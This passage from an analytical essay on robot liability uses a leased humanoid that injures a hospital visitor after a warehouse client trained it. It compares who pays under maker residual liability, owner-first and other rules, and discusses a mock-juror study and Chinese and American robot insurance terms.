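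But the warehouse did nothing unreasonable. Fast handling was safe in a building closed to the public, and the warehouse had no say in where the robot went next. If it had to pay anyway, it might insist that the owner delete the training at the end of the lease, which would be useful. It might also hide the training or not train the robot at all. When a developer has trained one shared model on data from many clients, there may be no single client to charge.

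Lawmakers could treat the owner's decision to keep the training as a separate change. That would put the cost on the business that knew where the habit came from and where the robot was going. It would also make the rule much harder to distinguish from ordinary owner liability.

### The maker pays when nobody was careless

Sometimes a robot injures someone although the operator was careful, the victim was careful and the robot had no defect in the legal sense. It may simply have met a situation that its designers did not foresee. The victim then usually bears the loss. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose that the maker should pay instead, a rule they call "manufacturer residual liability":

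| | Operator was careless | Operator was careful |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim was careless** | Operator, victim or both, depending on local negligence law | Victim |
| **Victim was careful** | Operator | Maker |

The proposed rule assumes that the operator has some control over the robot, even if only to maintain it and respond to its warnings. It also assumes that the victim is an outsider and that the maker is a single company that includes the programmers. Courts are assumed to be able to tell whether the operator and victim took enough care, but not whether the maker spent enough on safety research. The rule covers harm caused by the robot's decisions, but not harm caused by, for example, a failed brake.

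In their model, the expected harm is

(w × z / r) × p(x, y) × L

where w is how much the operator uses the robot, z is how much the victim does things that bring them near it, and r is the maker's spending on research. The chance of an accident, p, falls as the operator's care x and the victim's care y increase. L is the loss if an accident happens.

An operator that takes the legally required care pays nothing for accidents. One that takes less care may have to pay for them, so it is cheaper to be careful. The same reasoning applies to the victim. With both being careful, the maker pays for all remaining accidents, so it chooses r to minimise

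r + (w × z × p × L) / r

The minimum is at r = √(w × z × p × L). Suppose the product under the root is 400, with spending and harm in millions of dollars:

| Research spending | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 |

A maker that pays for the harm will spend $20 million, which is also the cheapest choice for society. If it paid for none of the harm, it would not have this reason to spend even $10 million.

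Guerra and colleagues expect two further benefits. Makers pay less compensation for safer robots, so competing makers can sell them for less, and buyers end up with safer robots even if they cannot judge safety themselves. Makers also have a reason to build in a recorder, because they escape liability if they prove that the operator was careless.

In the same model, the rule has a weakness. A careful hospital pays nothing for accidents however many trips it orders, so it will order too many. The maker can correct this by charging a fee for each use, equal to the extra harm expected from that use. If one pass in a million caused an accident like the visitor's, the fee would be 20 cents a pass. At 18,250 passes a year, the hospital would pay $3,650, about a tenth of its rent. Visitors pay no such fee, so nothing discourages them from going near the robot too often. For this reason, Guerra and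 colleagues call the result "second-best". They also acknowledge that nobody has tried the rule in practice.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt how much making the maker liable would achieve. The paper models an AI provider whose customers are companies that build products on its AI. In this model, if the provider becomes liable for accidents at those companies, it raises its fees to cover the cost, and nobody's safety investment or profit changes. The analysis covers only fees charged per unit of text and assumes that accident costs rise in proportion to output.

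The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the second model shifts the cost between businesses that already trade with each other and can adjust their prices, while the first shifts it away from a stranger who has no contract with anyone. Making the maker pay instead of the hospital may therefore change little if the two can bargain freely, but making the maker compensate a visitor who would otherwise get nothing should matter more.

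### Adding a second client and an owner

Guerra and colleagues mention leasing only as a way for makers to replace older robots. Their model has one operator and no separate owner, so it does not directly cover a robot that learns from one client and then injures someone while working for another.

It also assumes that once a maker has developed a safer robot, there is no meaningful risk that the technology "will be subsequently 'forgotten'". That is doubtful for a robot that clients can retrain, because Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning can erase most of what a robot model had learned.

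Using the earlier numbers, suppose clients' training destroys three-quarters of the benefit of the maker's research. The maker would now minimise r + 400 / (0.25 × r), so it would spend $40 million instead of $20 million. Even then, expected harm would be $40 million, and the total would double to $80 million. If owners could prevent the damage by resetting robots between leases, resetting would be worthwhile at any cost under $40 million. Under the published rule, however, the maker would get the saving even though the owners did the resetting.

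The second client also makes it harder to say who was careless. Guerra and colleagues list software alterations among the ways an operator can be negligent. But the warehouse altered the software, and the hospital, which had altered nothing, was operating the robot when it hit the visitor. If a court considered only the hospital's conduct and found it careful, the maker would pay for the warehouse's training and the owner's decision to keep that training.

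The simplest fix is to add the owner to the parties that can be found negligent. The owner would pay if it had skipped a reset or a reasonable handover test, and the maker would pay only if the owner had done both properly. A court can check a reset by comparing hashes, but it would have more trouble deciding whether the owner had tested enough situations with people nearby.

*Liability or No Liability?* (Parisi, 2023) extends the original idea to any third party that controls a risk, for precautions that courts cannot easily check. In one example, the company that runs a swimming pool pays for accidents in which neither the injurer nor the victim was careless. By the same reasoning, a robot's owner could pay for blameless accidents caused by training residue. But only the party left with the loss has a full incentive to take these hard-to-check precautions, and the law can leave the whole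 loss with only one party. If the owner paid for residue and the maker for faults in the original model, every case would again depend on tracing the cause.

Parisi would choose the party that can most easily influence the others. The owner is a plausible choice because it sets its clients' rents and decides which makers to buy from. If the maker owns the robots it leases, as Agility does, lawmakers don't have to choose between maker and owner.

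### A proposal for Chinese law

A proposal for humanoid accidents in China also places liability first on the maker, as the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent accidents most cheaply. The user can do little more than switch the robot on and off and choose among its functions, and the owner does not control its design. The maker understands the software, can correct it and can spread the cost of accidents through prices and insurance.

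Under this proposal, the maker would not pay for every blameless accident. The court would find that the software malfunctioned only if a reasonable person controlling the robot's movements would have avoided the harm. A maker that met official safety and transparency standards could also have a full or partial defence. To supply evidence, makers would file information about their algorithms with regulators and install recorders, and independent experts would test the software after an accident.

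The proposal also includes symbolic punishment, such as publicly deactivating the robot, for victims who feel betrayed by a humanlike machine. This might comfort some people, but it would not pay their medical bills, and destroying the robot too early could destroy evidence.

A reasonable porter would not swing a heavy crate past a visitor at two metres a second, so the hospital robot would probably count as having malfunctioned. The maker would be liable first and could use the owner's fault to reduce its liability. This seems a roundabout way to hold the owner responsible. The argument that owners cannot reduce the risk is convincing for a machine that stays as the factory built it, but here the owner could have restored an earlier file or set a speed limit.

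### Where jurors move the blame

Some people would like to blame the robot, but a court cannot order a robot to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested where that blame goes. Each of 199 mock jurors in the United States considered two of four cases about generative AI. The cases involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

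1. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person, and they divided the fault again among the other three.
3. The researchers explained some rules on compensation, and the jurors divided the fault once more while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

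Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault at least once. Including jurors who passed in only one case, 74 people did so, across 97 answers. When they had to reassign the AI system's share, they gave at least part of it to the victim or the user in 71 of those answers (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23, and both in 17.

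Under that measure, all the AI system's fault would naturally fall to the deploying company. Under a stricter measure, which allows every party's share to grow in proportion, blame moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

One juror began with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI system. Dividing the AI system's share among the other three in proportion to their own shares would have given the victim about 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The juror instead chose 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, so the company's share fell although it had deployed the system. If a jury similarly raised the hospital visitor's share from 10% to 25%, and the visitor's own fault reduced the award, the increase would cost the visitor $30,000.

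The calculator had little effect. Some of the rules have a threshold, such as one that makes a defendant liable for the whole loss once it has 51% of the fault. Among jurors who learned about such a rule, 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One juror did raise the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, but justified the change with an assumption that was not in the case.

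Nguyen and colleagues conclude that companies and users who handle generative AI carelessly should be jointly and severally liable. The victim could then collect from the company even if the jury shifted most of the blame to a user with little money. This would not help if the jury shifted the blame to the victim.

The jurors read short descriptions alone and did not deliberate. The study also had no control group that divided the fault twice without being told about the AI's legal status, so some jurors may have changed their answers even without that information. None of the cases involved a robot, an owner or an earlier client. If people react similarly to robots, though, they may blame the hospital for what is really the fault of the less visible owner. Under residual liability, a jury that wrongly found the hospital careless would also release the maker from liability.

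### What Chinese insurers sell

Any of these rules helps the visitor only if the business that has to pay can afford it. *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market* (An, 2025) reports that Ping An, CPIC and PICC have all launched robot cover since September 2025. In January 2026 Ping An added a product for leased robots, the first in China according to Asia Insurance Review's *Ping An P&C launches the first insurance policy* (2026). It covers both the hardware and liability for injuries to others, product quality and leaked information, according to (Re)in Asia's *Ping An pilots 'insurance + leasing' cover for embodied robots in China* (2026).

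In China's first reported payout on such a robot, PICC paid 5,976.87 yuan (about $880) on 17 April 2026 after a robot from the Shanghai rental platform Qingtianzu toppled over during use, according to Legal Daily. The sum is roughly two days' rent for a humanoid. Legal Daily mentions no injury, so the case gives little idea of how an insurer would treat a claim like the visitor's. Other payouts under the same type of cover followed, but most lessors the newspaper interviewed did not know how to insure their robots.

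In the city of Ningbo, the owner, manager or user of a humanoid robot can buy cover under CPIC's (中国太平洋财产保险) *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用综合保险（2025 版）条款* (2026), but the policy applies to robots at the address it lists. An owner with this cover should therefore change the listed address before sending the robot from the warehouse to the hospital. An optional addition, CPIC's *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用综合保险（2025 版）附加第三者责任保险条款* (2026), covers injuries to third parties while the insured business or a user it has permitted is using the robot.

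CPIC's separate policy for makers covers injuries caused by quality defects. The maker's insurer could argue that the crate habit came from the warehouse and was not a defect in the robot as sold. ZhongAn's policy for intelligent control systems covers design or operating faults, lost network signals and cyberattacks. It is also open to argument whether a robot has a "fault" if it moves exactly as a client trained it to.

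ZhongAn (众安在线财产保险), an online insurer, is stricter about changes to the robot. Its *具身智能机器人本体财产损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）* (2026), which covers damage to the robot itself, pays for damage from an operator's mistakes or inexperience, but not if someone has modified the robot or changed its original factory system. The clause does not require the change to have caused the damage. Merged weights could well count as a changed system, so an owner might lose cover for an ordinary fall.

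The same policy requires the insured business to report changes that significantly increase the danger. An owner also loses the payout if it gives up its claim against a client after an accident but before the insurer has paid. Chinese rental firms that absorb losses to keep a client's goodwill could easily make that mistake.

### Setting a price without past claims

Insurers normally set premiums using many years of similar claims, but Hu reports that Chinese robot insurers have almost no such record. Robots also change quickly between generations, and makers may not want to share their data. An employee of one insurer said the company negotiates terms case by case and works mainly with leading makers.

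An insurer can't estimate the average cost of injuries precisely from only a few accidents. Suppose it covers 500 robots for a year and one of them causes a $200,000 injury. The average cost is $400 per robot, but with only one accident, the 95% range for the true average runs from about $10 to $2,200. With no accidents, the upper bound would still be about $1,200.

Under one traditional rule of thumb, an insurer needs 1,082 claims before it relies entirely on its own figures for how often accidents happen. At one serious accident per 500 robots a year, that would take 541,000 robot-years. The robots would have new models long before then, and a fleet trained by many different clients would not be a uniform group anyway.

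Insurers can respond to this uncertainty by capping what they pay. EHangzhou's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025) describes two humanoids at a business incubator in Hubei province that cost about 5,000 yuan each to insure, with a maximum payout of 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000). If the policy covered the visitor's injury, someone would still have to pay the remaining $130,000.

Good records could lower insurance premiums. An owner that restored every robot to the same version before each lease would give its insurer a group of comparable machines. An insurer could also charge less for robots with separate adapters than for those with merged weights, because merging is harder to undo.

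### Exclusions in American policies

A hospital or warehouse in the United States would normally rely on its general liability policy. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, written by the data company Verisk, to these policies. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury arising from generative AI, which is defined to include systems that learn from data and produce content or responses. An insurer could argue that the movements a robot's model produces count as responses. The hospital would reply that the exclusion is meant for text, images and similar output. The exclusions are optional for insurers, so two hospitals with the same robot may have different cover.

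A maker's insurer may extend its policy to companies that distribute the maker's products, but the standard wording usually excludes any "physical or chemical change" that the distributor makes intentionally. Retraining a robot changes numbers in a computer's memory, and it is unclear whether that counts as a physical change. The same wording also excludes a distributor's failure to do its usual tests.

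Another common addition extends a client's policy to the owner of equipment the client leases, but it does not cover accidents that happen after the lease ends. If the warehouse had added the robot's owner to its policy, that policy would not cover the owner for the accident at the hospital, even though the warehouse's training helped cause it. The owner would need its own insurance, or cover under the hospital's policy.

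### The crate accident under the four rules

To compare the rules, assume that the warehouse trained the robot sensibly for its closed site and that the original model would have been safe. The owner was careless because it kept the training and sent the robot out without a test or a warning. The hospital took reasonable care, given what it knew. Everyone can pay, and no cap or indemnity applies.

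| Rule | Who pays the visitor $200,000 | Who bears the final cost | What each party would do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current client pays | Hospital | Hospital | The hospital asks about earlier training and tests the robot on site. The owner resets it only if clients will pay for that. The warehouse and maker change little. |
| Owner pays first | Owner | Owner, because nobody else was at fault | The owner resets or tests every returned robot. The clients and maker keep records to defend themselves. |
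| Whoever made the change pays | Warehouse | Warehouse, or the owner if keeping the training counts as a change | The warehouse trains less or demands deletion. The owner acts only if it could have to pay. The hospital and maker change little. |
| Maker pays if nobody was careless, as published | Maker | Maker, which may raise its prices | The maker adds a speed limit that training cannot override, and a recorder. The hospital takes the required care. The owner and warehouse change little. |
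| The same rule, with the owner's care included | Owner | Owner | The owner resets and tests. The maker still improves the original model. The clients take the required care. |

The owner-first rule and the extended version of residual liability both put the cost on the business that could most easily have prevented this accident. But when everyone, including the owner, has been careful, the owner would bear the loss under the owner-first rule and the maker would under residual liability.

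### If the hospital knew about the training

Suppose instead that the owner told the hospital before the lease that the robot had learned to move crates at two metres a second and that people should stay well clear of it. The hospital accepted the robot anyway and ran it near visitors without lowering its speed limit. Suppose also that a court would put 75% of the fault on the hospital and 25% on the owner, because the owner still should have tested the robot for its new job.

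Under the client-pays rule, the hospital would still bear $200,000, but it would have had a chance to refuse the robot or negotiate a lower rent. Under the owner-first rule, the owner would pay the visitor, recover $150,000 from the hospital, and bear the remaining $50,000. A rule that charged whoever did the training has a serious weakness, because the warehouse would still owe the full $200,000 even though two other businesses had since knowingly accepted the risk.

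Under residual liability as published, the hospital would now be a careless operator and would pay everything. If the law also considered the owner's care, the hospital would pay $150,000 and the owner $50,000. The maker would pay nothing in either case.

The visitor accepted none of this, so the owner's disclosure to the hospital should not reduce the visitor's compensation. A vague disclosure should not protect the owner either. If every lease said only that the robot "may contain earlier training", the hospital would not learn how fast the robot swings a crate. The owner would have to state the task, the speed and the conditions in which it had tested the robot.

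The hospital might also have to pass that information to its insurer. If its policy included a reporting duty like ZhongAn's and the hospital did not report the faster movements, the insurer could refuse to pay, and the visitor's compensation would depend on what the hospital itself could pay.
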